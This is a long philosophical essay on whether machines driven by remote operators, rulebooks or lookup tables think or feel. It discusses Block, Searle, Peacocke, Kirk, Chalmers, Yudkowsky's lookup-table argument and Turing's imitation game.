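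Block's counterexample involves people much smaller than electrons, who live in a distant region where matter is infinitely divisible. They build spaceships the size of our elementary particles and fly them so that the ships behave exactly as our particles do. You settle there without knowing this, eat the local plants and breathe the local air, and after a few years your body consists mostly of spaceships. Block thinks you would still think and feel pain as before, because the chemistry of your neurons would work the same way.

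Block accepts that a mind can depend on the work of countless people who know nothing about it, but he doubts that the people of China do the right kind of work. The spaceship crews leave your psychology and your neurons as they were, whereas the citizens with their radios need only reproduce a table. He suggests that our intuitions about the two cases reflect the reasonable view that our mental states depend on our having the psychology or nervous system we have.

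This explanation is less helpful when each citizen stands in for a neuron, because the system may then share our psychology and lack only our chemistry. Ian Phillips discusses this case in a review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness* (edited by Adam Pautz and Daniel Stoljar, 2019). Block still doubts that such a system has experiences, because nothing in psychology as we can now conceive of it explains them. Phillips replies that someone could say the same about physiology. We are both creatures with brains and information-processing systems, so we know that both can have experiences. Phillips cannot see why Block prefers the description in terms of brains.

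Some of Block's readers are more confident than he is. Michael Tye, who contributed to the 2019 collection, is certain that the nation feels nothing, because he regards it as essentially a large corporation. He thinks dismantling it after its hour would patently not be wrong. Phillips points out that Tye uses words like "surely" where he needs an argument, and that people have also denied minds to others who seemed alien to them. Block has called his own example less than overwhelmingly powerful. In the collection, he tells Tye that the system has no experiences because it lacks the biological mechanisms behind ours, but he tells another contributor, Brian McLaughlin, that we have no conception of how to find out that such a system is conscious.

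### One person who does all the work

Block's main doubt is about experience, while John Searle's is about understanding, and Searle's example needs only one operator. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about story-reading programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, by using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle set out to refute what he calls strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands such stories.

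John Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching the shapes in one batch with those in another and for sending certain shapes back out. He doesn't know that the batches contain information about restaurants, a story and some questions, or that the shapes he sends out are answers. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. People also send him stories and questions in English, and to them his English answers look just as good as his Chinese ones. But he understands only the English, and he produces the Chinese answers by matching shapes that mean nothing to him.

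Searle does everything that a computer running the program does, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. His argument covers far more than the lookup-table machine, because the rules can be any program, including one that learns, reasons and keeps notes. If he is right, an answer about the hamburger expresses no belief of his or the room's. He says that any meaning a computer's symbols appear to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it.

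Proponents of the systems reply, the most common objection, accept that the man does not understand Chinese. They argue that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the notes and the stored information, and that the whole system does understand. On their view, the answer about the hamburger expresses the system's belief, just as what a woman says expresses her belief and not that of some part of her brain.

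Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the stored information, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still would not understand Chinese, so the system would not either.

That last step is doubtful, because things can go on in a person that he does not do or know about himself. Jack Copeland, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, says that parts of our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though most of us have no idea how to solve one. Similarly, something in the man who has memorised the rules might understand Chinese although the man does not. Copeland doesn't claim to have shown that anything in the man does understand it.

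Searle considers the idea that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replies that they are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, and Searle's opponents already agree that the man doesn't understand them. If the Chinese subsystem knows anything, we would expect it to know about hamburgers rather than squiggles, just as English speakers know about hamburgers rather than their own nerve impulses.

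Searle's complaint about evidence is better. He says that his opponents' only reason for crediting the system with understanding is that it gives the right answers by running a program, and the dispute is about whether that is enough. If it were enough, he argues, we might have to say that stomachs understand things, since we can also describe a stomach as processing information.

### A mind for the program

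A variant of the systems reply attributes understanding to a further mind, which is created by running the program and is distinct from both the man and the whole system. The answers express this mind's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the virtual mind reply and describes David Cole's argument for it. Searle's questions are all about a man in a restaurant, but people might also ask the room how tall it is, what it had for breakfast or what it thinks of Mao. The Chinese answers would not give Searle's height, breakfast or opinions. He is not their source, and his character has no effect on them except through his industriousness.

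Cole adds that one program could answer questions in both Chinese and Korean. The two sets of answers might show different memories and conflicting opinions, and each respondent might deny knowing the other's language. A single mind could hardly have all these traits, so any understanding here would belong to two minds, and neither could simply be the system that runs both.

We earlier treated a woman who works at three reception desks as one person using three machines, partly because she remembers at each desk what happened at the others. In Cole's example the memories don't carry over, so we can't use the same argument to show that there is only one mind. But separate sets of traits don't show that there are any minds. A novelist can give two characters different memories and opinions, though neither character thinks anything. Cole's argument supports the claim that if the Chinese answers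 express someone's understanding, that understanding is not the operator's.

A functionalist can explain how a mind created by a program would differ from a character in a novel. The character's "memories" affect the story only because the novelist keeps them in her own mind. In the room, an entry in the notes might record what the visitor said an hour ago and affect many later answers, even though the man can't read it. The entry functions as a memory, but it isn't one of the man's memories. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, compare this with an Apple computer that imitates a machine running Windows. The Apple operating system can list the menus in its own windows but not those in the window that shows the imitated machine, even though it does all the calculations that produce them.

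Searle's general answer still applies, since he denies that any arrangement of symbols gives them meaning. The physicist Roger Penrose, who is sympathetic to Searle, finds it very implausible that carrying out a procedure could produce an understanding that has no effect on the consciousness of the person carrying it out. But the spaceship crews in Block's example show that one person's experiences can depend on other people's work without those people noticing, so Penrose needs a reason to treat the man in the room differently.

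### Giving the room a robot

Many critics agree with Searle that the room, as he first describes it, does not understand Chinese. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson argue that the system can respond to the word for "book" but not to a book. This concern motivates the robot reply, in which the program controls a body with a camera, arms and legs. The symbols would then affect, and be affected by, the things they are supposed to be about, and an observer would no longer get to decide whether the system was talking about hamburgers or something else.

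Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from its camera, and some that he sends out drive its motors, but he doesn't know this and just matches their shapes as before. He calls himself "the robot's homunculus", the little man in its head. He concludes that the robot has no beliefs or desires and that he has none of the relevant ones either, so if it says "I see a hamburger", neither of them has the belief that the sentence appears to express.

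Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson describe nearly the same case and reach the opposite conclusion. Their operator, Tex, sits in a laboratory in Dallas and exchanges signals by radio with a robot in Hong Kong. His instruction book contains a program for the mind of a Cantonese-speaking woman, whom they call Lin, and the robot behaves just as she would. As the robot enters Kowloon, Lin may believe that she is entering Kowloon, while Tex may never have heard of the place. She consists of the book, the robot, the radio and parts of Tex's brain. If Tex memorises the book, they say, Lin and Tex share a brain, much as people have supposed distinct individuals do in cases of multiple personality. Lin still depends on Tex to keep following the instructions.

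Asking Tex cannot settle the matter, because both sides expect him to know nothing about Kowloon. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not settle it either. In the example, a giant robot smashes much of Tokyo while Searle, unaware of this, follows the program in his room. Searle is not guilty, because he is not the agent. But his innocence does not prove that the robot is an agent, since nobody is guilty when a landslide destroys a town.

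The philosopher Jerry Fodor took a position between the two. In 1980 he thought a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have beliefs about it, but connections running through a man in the robot's head were not the right ones. He later argued that each symbol must directly cause the next step, so a man who intervenes between them is not really running the program. Searle called this later argument perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received.

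The Stanford entry contains a case that makes Fodor's restriction look too strict. Surgeons replace a patient's failed neuron with an artificial one, which a man in a distant room controls by following rules. When a light comes on, he works some switches, and the artificial neuron does what the old one would have done. It would be strange to say that the patient has lost a belief because a man now helps to run one of his neurons. As the patient's disease progresses, the man takes over more neurons. Controlling one neuron this way probably makes no difference to the patient's mind, but it doesn't follow that controlling the whole brain this way would make none.

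Searle also considers a robot that has a simulated human brain and behaves indistinguishably from a person. He agrees that we would find it irresistible to credit this robot with a mind if we knew nothing more about it. But he says that if we learned that a man inside was shuffling symbols that meant nothing to him, we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". We would no longer need to attribute beliefs to the robot to explain what it did, and the only beliefs and intentions involved would be the man's, which are about symbols.

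Searle would not conclude that a person has no beliefs just because we could give a complete account of her nerve impulses, so being able to explain the robot's behaviour step by step can't be enough to show that it has none. He thinks brains have causal powers that produce understanding and that a program lacks them. He allows that other materials might have such powers, and says scientists would have to find out which do. His verdict on the robot therefore relies on a claim about brains that the story of the room does not establish.

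### The Martian marionette

In 1983 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a human body that has no brain and is controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer stores a vast but finite number of statements about what a typical human would do, given each possible history and present stimulation. The Body, as Peacocke calls it, therefore behaves just as a human would in all circumstances. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, quotes Peacocke's verdict that the Body has no propositional attitudes and is "just a Martian marionette", so that even if it says it is going to rain, it does not believe this.

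Byrne thinks the word "marionette" misleadingly suggests that the Body has no beliefs because someone far away controls it. He argues that our considered opinion of the Body's mental life should stay the same if we shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it in the Body's skull. He finds Peacocke's verdict debatable, but he thinks that whether it is right does not depend on the distance to Mars or the Martians' evil intentions.

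He seems to be right about this example, because no Martian has to watch the Body or decide what it says. If the Body has no beliefs, a likelier reason is that the computer only looks up what a human would do, and it would still do that if it were inside the skull. If a Martian chose each of the Body's words, the words would express her thoughts, wherever she was.

Byrne discusses the Body because it might seem to threaten a theory he calls interpretivism, which he finds in the work of Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. The theory holds that someone believes that it is raining if and only if an ideal interpreter with suitable information would attribute that belief to them. Dennett's interpreter resembles an invisible onlooker who applies our everyday methods of judging people with unlimited concentration and without error. Davidson's is more like a scientist in an utterly strange country,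 who notes which sounds people make when it rains. The interpreter can't know from the start what her subjects believe in either version, because that would make the theory trivial.

An interpreter who only watched the Body would attribute beliefs to it. Interpretivists could avoid this by letting her know how the computer works and revise her verdict accordingly, since how it works isn't a fact about anybody's beliefs. But Byrne notes that Dennett and Davidson don't think the interpreter needs to look inside anyone's head. If they are right, they have to accept that the Body has beliefs. Similarly, an interpreter who watched Tex and Lin would presumably credit Tex with beliefs about squiggles and Lin with a belief about Kowloon.

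Interpretivists would have a worse problem if the Body lacked beliefs because thinking puppeteers controlled it. The interpreter would then have to find out whether the Martians think. We couldn't simply tell her, because she is supposed to work out who thinks. If she studied the Martians, she might find signs that they were puppets of the Venusians, and that the Venusians were puppets of the Plutonians. She would have to judge the Plutonians before the Venusians, and the Venusians before the Martians. If the series had no end, she would never reach a verdict on any of them, although on this theory whether they have beliefs depends on what her verdict would be.

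Byrne avoids this regress by arguing that Peacocke's example does not need thinking puppeteers. But a reception robot with a live operator does need a thinker. In practice the interpreter could follow the radio link to the operator, whom nobody controls, interpret her first and then treat the robot as her instrument. This works as long as the series of controllers ends. Interpretivists can't assume that it does, because they claim to know their theory a priori, and an endless series of puppeteers seems at least conceivable. They also can't have the interpreter deny beliefs to every body that takes its instructions by radio, because that would deny them to Dennett in his own story, where his brain controls his body by radio from Houston.

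Byrne rejects interpretivism on other grounds. Suppose you glimpse a rabbit in tall grass and briefly believe there is a rabbit ahead, but you give no sign of it and soon forget. You had the belief, but an interpreter who knows only what you actually did will miss it. She would have to know what you would have done in other circumstances, such as meeting a hunter who was looking for rabbits, and ordinary interpreters don't have vast amounts of such knowledge. Even that knowledge would not help her exclude the Body, because its computer also produces the right behavior in other circumstances.

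### Two clerks at the reception desk

Suppose a visitor asks a reception robot whether the café is still open, and a clerk in the back room produces the reply, "It's just closed." If the clerk speaks the visitor's language and comes up with the answer himself, the reply expresses his belief, just as a remote operator's reply would express hers.

Suppose the operator doesn't know the language. The visitor's question and the signals from the robot's camera reach him as shapes, and he follows the rulebook, makes marks in a notebook and sends out other shapes. He may have seen a waiter lock the café door, but the robot would have given the same reply if he had thought the café was open. If he skips a line in the rulebook, he may spoil the reply, but the change won't reflect what he thinks, so he can't lie to the visitor.

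Whether the reply expresses anyone else's belief depends on what is in the rulebook and the notebook. If the rulebook just pairs the question with a sentence its author composed, the reply expresses at most what the author believed about closing times. But perhaps a mark in the notebook changed when the waiter locked the door, and the same mark now makes the robot send hungry visitors to the bar and stop recommending the soup. A functionalist could say that this mark plays the role of a belief that the café is closed. The belief would be the robot's, or Lin's if the program is hers, and the clerk could remove it by tearing out the page without knowing he had done so. Searle would say that the mark is only ink and means something only to the people who wrote the rules or use the robot.

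Even a functionalist who calls this mark a belief might hesitate to call another mark an ache just because it changed when the robot's shoulder joint was under strain. Block's doubts about whether a nation could feel pain apply here too.

The clerk may eventually learn what the symbols mean. The philosopher Tim Crane thinks that Searle's operator would soon do so if he began to act in the world of Chinese people. If the clerk has a window onto the lobby, he might learn which shapes people use for the café. Suppose the rulebook then leads him to the shapes for "open" when he knows that the café has closed. If he sends them, he knowingly lets the robot mislead the visitor, but the answer does not express his own belief. If he replaces them with the shapes for "closed", the robot gives that answer because the clerk believes it.

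## Is a remotely operated or replaying machine a philosophical zombie?

Many people would call a robot a zombie if it complained about its shoulder but felt nothing. Philosophers use the word for several imaginary beings, all of which lack conscious experience. A philosophical zombie, in the strict sense, is physically identical to a conscious person, down to the smallest details of the neurons. A behavioural zombie only has to behave exactly like a conscious person, and it can be made of any material. A functional duplicate without experience has inner states that play the same causal roles as a person's beliefs, desires and pains.

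Writers don't always distinguish between kinds of zombie. *Zombie Killer* (Thomas, 1996) describes zombies as indistinguishable from humans in behaviour and function, and perhaps physically too. But each kind of zombie threatens a different theory. If behavioural zombies are possible, behaviourism is false, because there is more to feeling pain than behaving in certain ways. If functional duplicates without experience are possible, functionalism is false, at least about experience. Strict zombies, which are physical duplicates without experience, threaten physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical.

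### Kirk's puppets

Kirk explains in *Zapping the Zombies* that the zombies of Caribbean folklore are corpses that magicians control like marionettes. In that respect they are more like a remotely operated robot than a philosopher's zombie, which nobody controls.

Robert Kirk, a British philosopher, brought the word "zombie" into the philosophy of mind. *Роберт Кірк — засновник філософських зомбі* ("Robert Kirk, founder of philosophical zombies"; Leonov, 2016) retells his account of how this happened. Kirk had hurried through the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's work with a first-year class when a student, thinking of voodoo, objected that zombies exist. Her remark turned Kirk from a stubborn physicalist into a zombie enthusiast, and in 1974 he published two papers against physicalism.

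The first, "Sentience and Behaviour", is about a man named Dan, who cuts his hand badly. He winces, groans and cries that it hurts like hell, but he insists that he feels no pain and can't control what he is doing, as if he were a puppet. Six months later he loses his sense of smell, yet he still sniffs roses with a look of pleasure and praises their scent. He then loses his other senses, sight and hearing last, and from then on he behaves normally. Some close friends suspect that he is "silent and dark within", but since he acts as though he had lost nothing, they decide that he is all right.

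Dan's story is persuasive while he still has some of his senses, because he can tell his friends that his groans don't express pain. At the last stage he stops protesting, so he gives no testimony about the step that would make him a zombie. Kirk later wrote in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* (2003) that the story seems to depend on much the same intuitions as the idea of a zombie.

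The second paper, "Zombies v. Materialists", describes something much closer to a remotely operated machine. Gulliver meets a people even smaller than the Lilliputians and technically far ahead of us. A team of their scientists moves into his head and disconnects the nerves to and from his brain. They monitor the signals from his senses and send their own to his muscles, so that the body behaves just as a man would. Kirk names the result Zulliver and thinks of it as a puppet whose puppeteers live inside it. When something strikes the body, it winces and groans. The team's work then fills the causal role that some theories identify with pain, but Kirk argues that this doesn't show that Zulliver feels any.

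Zulliver groans because the scientists have worked out that a man would groan at that point. The groan reflects their knowledge of how people behave, much as Otto's complaints about his shoulder reflect what his operator knows about grumpy old machines. The case is a problem for behaviourists, who have to say that Zulliver is in pain. Kirk also used it against physicalism, by attacking what he called the Entailment Thesis, that the physical facts entail the psychological ones. It is much weaker against physicalism, because a head in which tiny scientists run the body differs physically from one in which a brain does. A physicalist can therefore say that only the person with the brain feels pain.

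### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers made the most systematic use of zombies, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the issue with an image from Saul Kripke, in which God has just created the entire physical universe. A physicalist has to say that this also settled who feels what. If God still had to do something more to give people experiences, he could have stopped there and left a world of zombies who do everything we do, including writing books about consciousness.

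In its simplest form, Chalmers's argument is that zombies are conceivable and whatever is conceivable is possible, so zombies are possible and physicalism is false. "Conceivable" here means that reasoning alone could not rule zombies out. Hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist, and the argument would work even if the laws of nature prevented them from existing. It therefore doesn't conflict with the argument about Blocky, which Pelczar adapted from Chalmers, because that argument concerns only what the laws of nature allow.

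Chalmers supports the first premise with a variant of Block's body run by little men, in which each little man replaces one neuron. He needs to show only that it makes sense to wonder whether this system feels nothing, not that it actually feels nothing. He then asks why a lack of experience should be any harder to conceive of once neurons replace the little men. So the body run by little men isn't a zombie, but it may help someone conceive of one.

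Many physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible. We needed chemistry to discover that water is H2O, but it doesn't follow that water could have been something else. Similarly, if pain is identical with a certain brain state, nobody could be in that state without pain, however easily we imagine it. Chalmers replies by distinguishing two senses of "conceivable", and argues that physicalists can avoid his conclusion only by adopting a very unusual form of their view. Another objection appeals to "anti-zombies", duplicates of us whose physical nature is enough to make them conscious. They seem conceivable too, but they and zombies can't both be possible, because the same physical facts would have to be enough for consciousness in one case and not in the other. This suggests that things we seem able to conceive of aren't always possible.

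Kirk eventually decided that zombies are inconceivable. He argues that anyone who can conceive of them can also conceive of a person made up of a zombie's body plus experiences that have no effects. He imagines a zombie twin, Zob, whose brain begins to produce moving pictures on the soles of his feet. The pictures match everything Kirk sees, but Zob never looks at his soles, so none of his thoughts are about the pictures. Kirk says that experiences without effects would be just as inaccessible, so a person who had them could not think about or compare them. Sepetyi (2021) answers that Kirk assumes thinking is physical, which someone who believes zombies are possible can deny.

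Kirk's argument resembles the condition we have been applying to machines, that words express a state only if the state affects the words. If your ache had no effects, saying "My shoulder aches" would not express it. A dualist can avoid this conclusion by holding that our experiences affect our bodies, but must then deny that every physical event has a physical cause.

### How the four machines fare

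None of the four ways of producing the receptionist's answers makes the robot a philosophical zombie. To be one, it would need a human body and a working human brain. Improving its behaviour wouldn't make it one, because even a robot that nobody could tell from a woman would have a radio, a tape or a processor instead of neurons.

The other two definitions are easier to meet. The table below assumes that the robot has a lifelike body and that the people or programs behind it are as good as possible.

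| Where the answers come from | Philosophical zombie? | Functional duplicate without experience? | Behavioural zombie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote operator | No | No | Only if we count the robot alone |
| Stored replies | No | No | Yes, if the table is complete and feels nothing |
| A clerk following rules | No | Yes, if the rules reproduce the organisation of a mind and the system feels nothing | Yes, if the system feels nothing |
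| A program in the robot | No | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes, if the robot feels nothing |

The conditions about feeling are the ones philosophers dispute. A functionalist will say that nothing can meet the conditions in the third column, because anything organised like a mind has a mind. Pelczar would say that a complete lookup table with the right inputs and outputs does feel something. A machine with a limited stock of recordings, such as the one that replays Pinchas Gutter's interview, isn't even a behavioural zombie, since a visitor can soon find a question it handles badly.

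The clerk has experiences, such as boredom and a sore shoulder, but they don't prevent the system from being a zombie, because they aren't the system's experiences. A bus doesn't feel anything just because its passengers do. The clerk's boredom also has nothing to do with what the robot says, just as the passengers' moods have nothing to do with the bus's route.

The remote operator is different because her thinking determines what the robot says. If we count only the robot in the lobby, it looks like a behavioural zombie, because it moves and talks like a conscious person but feels nothing. If we also count the operator, the thing that talks to visitors includes a woman who understands them and may feel sorry for them, so it isn't a zombie. Dennett's body under Tulsa, counted without his brain in Houston, is also a walking, talking body that feels nothing, but nobody would conclude that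 Dennett was a zombie.

Counting the robot alone is also inconsistent. If we leave out the operator, we should also leave out what she contributes, and without her the robot gives no answers. It is a behavioural zombie only if we include her when we ask how it behaves and exclude her when we ask what it feels. The complete table avoids this inconsistency because it keeps answering without the people who worked on it.

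People also use "zombie" loosely for chatbots. In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) imagine a chatbot, Z, that excels on every possible language test, seemingly without experience. They call it the chatbot equivalent of a philosophical zombie. Since Z runs on ordinary computer hardware, it is at most a behavioural zombie, and only in typed conversation. They add that Z can't simply have memorised its answers, because there are infinitely many possible texts and finite hardware can't store them all. That is true if conversations can be any length, but Block's machine has to converse for only an hour, so it needs to store only finitely many conversations.

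### The Zombie Master

According to Dennett, the only defence of zombies he had seen that didn't assume its conclusion relied on a descendant of Block's table. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky (2008) tries to answer such a defence. GLUT stands for "giant lookup table", here one that replaces a human brain and has an entry for every possible sensory input. GAZP stands for "Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle", roughly the claim that if we trace talk about consciousness back to its causes, we generally find consciousness.

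Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI, agrees that the table isn't a zombie in the classic sense, because it is physically unlike a brain. He worries that it might be a "Zombie Master", a separate, unconscious system that controls a body and makes it talk about consciousness for some reason other than being conscious. The table seems a perfect example. Looking up an entry is so simple that balls rolling down switched tracks into a trough could do it, yet the body writes philosophy papers about its inner life. If consciousness played no part in producing those papers, the principle is wrong.

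Yudkowsky replies by adapting a game that the physicist Richard Feynman played with his father, which traced the energy that moves a toy back to its wound spring, the boy who wound it, the food he ate, and the sunlight that grew the food. Yudkowsky traces improbability instead of energy. Hardly any of the possible tables would make a body talk like a person, so he asks how the body came to have one that does.

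The obvious answer is that someone worked the table out from a detailed description of a human brain. In that case the papers are about consciousness because the brain's way of working, which the computation carried out, was conscious. The table is then no more a zombie than a mobile phone is when it passes on a philosophy lecture. (Yudkowsky remarks that the computation would have created an unimaginable number of people, some in extreme pain and most of them driven mad by a world that made no sense.)

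A philosopher might answer that the table came from a random source, such as a quantum device. Yudkowsky accepts an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every outcome happens in some branch of the universe, so four random binary digits produce sixteen sets of branches. Generating a table this way produces every possible table, and somebody or something still has to select one that matches a human brain. Yudkowsky thinks that whatever could do this on purpose is probably conscious, so he still regards the table as a phone connected to a conscious mind, with one more step in between.

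The philosopher can then insist that someone reached into the bin and drew the right table by pure chance. Yudkowsky at first replies that the improbability now comes from the philosopher who made up the story, and from our own brains, which fill in the table's answers. But he then concedes that if someone really did draw such a table by chance, it would not be conscious, because there has to be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs.

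The reply about the philosopher is the weakest part of the argument. It explains why we are discussing this table rather than one that produces gibberish, but not why the table gives sensible answers in the story. Every imaginary case has a conscious author, but the events in it need not have a conscious cause. A novelist can describe a storm on a lifeless planet, for example. The concession is therefore Yudkowsky's only answer to a table that came about by chance.

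### A mind that has already finished

The comparison with a phone works best as an explanation of where the words come from. If the table came from a description of a woman's brain, the remark "I can't describe what pain is like" gets its content from how she thinks. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, mitchell_porter2, objected that no human takes part in the table's operation. He asked whether two physically identical things could differ in whether they are conscious because they came about differently.

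Yudkowsky says that the consciousness was in whatever produced or chose the computed table. He doesn't say that the table itself is conscious. A behavioural zombie is anything that behaves like a conscious person but has no experience, however it came about. If the computed table feels nothing, it fits that definition as well as the table made by chance does. Yudkowsky has shown at most that there was consciousness somewhere in the computed table's history.

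Insults show how the table differs from a phone. A visitor who insults a robot with a live operator may hurt the operator's feelings. Suppose he instead insults a robot that runs on the computed table, and it says, "That was unkind." If the computation was conscious, someone was hurt by exactly this remark, whereas Gutter never heard his visitors' questions. But that person was hurt before the visitor arrived, and would have been hurt even if he had been polite, because the computation had to cover both possibilities. So the visitor hasn't hurt anyone by insulting the robot.

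Tracing an improbable arrangement back to its origin does not always lead to a mind, either. Human brains are extremely improbable arrangements of matter, and they came from natural selection, which can pick out very unlikely arrangements without thinking. Another commenter, JulianMorrison, pointed out that life began with a lucky accident and eventually became conscious without any conscious origin. Yudkowsky's suspicion about the bin is still reasonable, because the obvious way to find a table that talks exactly like a human being is to compare the tables with an actual human.

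A commenter named Psy-Kosh asked why, if the consciousness belongs to the process that made the table, an artificial intelligence's consciousness shouldn't also belong to the process that made it. This is a good question, because Yudkowsky's method doesn't specify which stage in a causal history does the thinking. To decide, we need something like Block's distinction between a pun that a programmer stored and one that a machine came up with.

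Yudkowsky also mentions a chatbot that remixes what people have written about consciousness, and says that those people were conscious. Language models learn from a great deal of such writing, which may be enough to explain any claim of an inner life in their output. Such a claim is therefore poor evidence on its own that a model has an inner life, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks one, since people also learn to talk about their inner lives from others.

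### A table that arose by chance

A lookup table drawn at random is so unlikely to talk like a person that one of Yudkowsky's commenters said he didn't care about the possibility. He would be right in everyday life, but behaviourism is a claim about what it is to have a mind, so it has to fit imaginary cases too, as with Block's machine.

Behaviourism implies that a table able to produce every answer a conscious person could give has the mental states its answers appear to express. If the table doesn't have those states, behaviourism is false, and so is input-output functionalism. When the table has an author, a behaviourist might attribute the states to the author instead. But if the table arose by chance, nobody has ever had them.

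Yudkowsky gives very little reason for thinking that the table feels nothing. He says there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs, since otherwise even a table would be conscious. This won't persuade anyone who already thinks the table is conscious, as several of his commenters said they did. Block's complaint that the table merely searches is a better reason, at least for denying that it thinks.

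Nick Tarleton, another commenter, raised a harder objection for the other side. Suppose we keep only a few entries of the giant table, enough for one short conversation. In that conversation, the small table behaves exactly like the giant one. So if the giant table is conscious, either the small one is conscious too, or the giant one owes its consciousness to entries it never uses in that conversation.

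A behaviourist can accept the second option for beliefs. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and you may believe that the fire exit is behind the lifts even if nobody ever asks you. The second option is much less plausible for an ache, because it is strange to think that deleting answers to questions nobody will ask could end one that is going on now. Tarleton's example therefore counts more heavily against a behaviourist account of sensations than against one of beliefs.

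None of this is a problem for physicalism. Physicalists say that the physical facts determine who feels what, and the table differs physically from a person in almost every respect. If the person feels pain and the table doesn't, those differences might explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many physicalists readily accept that something could behave or even function like us without experience. To refute them, we would need a physical duplicate of a person that felt nothing. If chance assembled an atom-for-atom copy of your body, a physicalist would expect it to feel what you feel.

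Suppose a lookup table's history decided whether it was conscious, so that only one of two identical tables felt anything, because it was computed from a brain. This would be very strange, but it would not refute physicalism, since the two tables would still have different physical histories. Similarly, a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery can be identical in paper and ink, but only the genuine one is money because of where it came from, and nobody concludes that it contains something non-physical.

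## Can a conversation reveal where a machine's answers come from?

A visitor at the reception desk usually can't open the robot up or follow its radio link, but he can talk to it. The mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known proposal for learning about a machine this way. His *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) starts with a guessing game for three people. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead him, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. He meant this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss.

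In most later versions of Turing's test, the judge has to tell a machine from a person. People often quote Turing's prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this was a forecast, not the standard for passing.

Typed messages keep the machine's looks and voice out of the game, but they also hide how its answers reach the teleprinter. Turing never explicitly forbids people from helping the machine, although the game would be pointless if they could. He allows only digital computers to play the machine's part and wants to exclude "men born in the usual manner". He describes a digital computer as a machine that can do anything a human clerk could do by following a rulebook exactly, with plenty of paper. So a clerk who carried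 out the program by hand would presumably change only the machine's speed, but a person who decided what to say would be playing in its place.

Turing comes closest to requiring that competitors get no outside help when he discusses telepathy, for which he thought the statistical evidence was overwhelming. In his example, an interrogator asks each competitor to name the suit of the card in his hand. A man who is a good telepathic receiver gets 130 out of 400 right, while a computer guessing at random gets 104, so the interrogator can tell them apart. Turing compares this to a competitor listening to the interrogator through the wall, and suggests putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room". He wanted the room to keep out the interrogator's thoughts, but it would also have to block help from anyone else. Few people now share his worry about telepathy, but a radio would defeat the purpose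 of the test in much the same way.

Organisers of real contests had to state the condition explicitly. Neumann, Reichenberger and Ziegler (2009), in *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet*, say that a program is certainly cheating if it connects to a human through a messaging service. They quote a rule from the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest based on Turing's game, that required entrants to submit all the programs their entry needed. A program that is submitted complete and runs on the organisers' computer cannot get help from a remote person.

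### What a pass leaves open

If the organisers don't enforce such a rule, a remotely operated machine passes without any clever engineering. If our operator types the robot's side of the conversation, the judge is comparing two people, and he can only guess if both try to seem human. He would be right to think that whoever is answering him understands his questions, but wrong to credit the robot with that understanding, as some spectators credited the Turk with its hidden operator's skill at chess. A pass is evidence about everything that helped to produce the answers, and the judge cannot see what that includes.

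Recordings are easier to detect, and Turing considered one. Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, had said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. He added that artificially signalling a feeling was "an easy contrivance". Turing took this phrase to cover devices such as a record of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on. In response, he proposed an oral examination, the kind teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

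In Turing's example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the sonnet's first line, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness explains that the phrase means a typical one. A recording could give such answers only if someone had foreseen every question, and storing enough replies soon becomes physically impossible. But the examination can't expose a hidden operator, who may know enough about sonnets to answer the questions.

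Even if we could exclude operators and recordings, we could learn little from the answers about how the machine produces them. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took in one sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its response to a new number. He was arguing that human behaviour might follow laws we haven't found, but the example also shows how hard it can be to work out even a simple program from its inputs and outputs. For most functionalists, a transcript is therefore only indirect evidence of beliefs, and even input-output functionalists need to know whether the replies come from inside the machine.

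### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, wrote the first famous conversation program, ELIZA, between 1964 and 1966. It parodied a psychotherapist who mostly encourages patients to go on talking. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and turned the user's statement into a question or a prompt. If our visitor had told ELIZA that he was worried about his shoulder, it might have asked how long he had been worried about his shoulder. Neumann and colleagues recount that ELIZA fooled many of its "patients", which surprised Weizenbaum.

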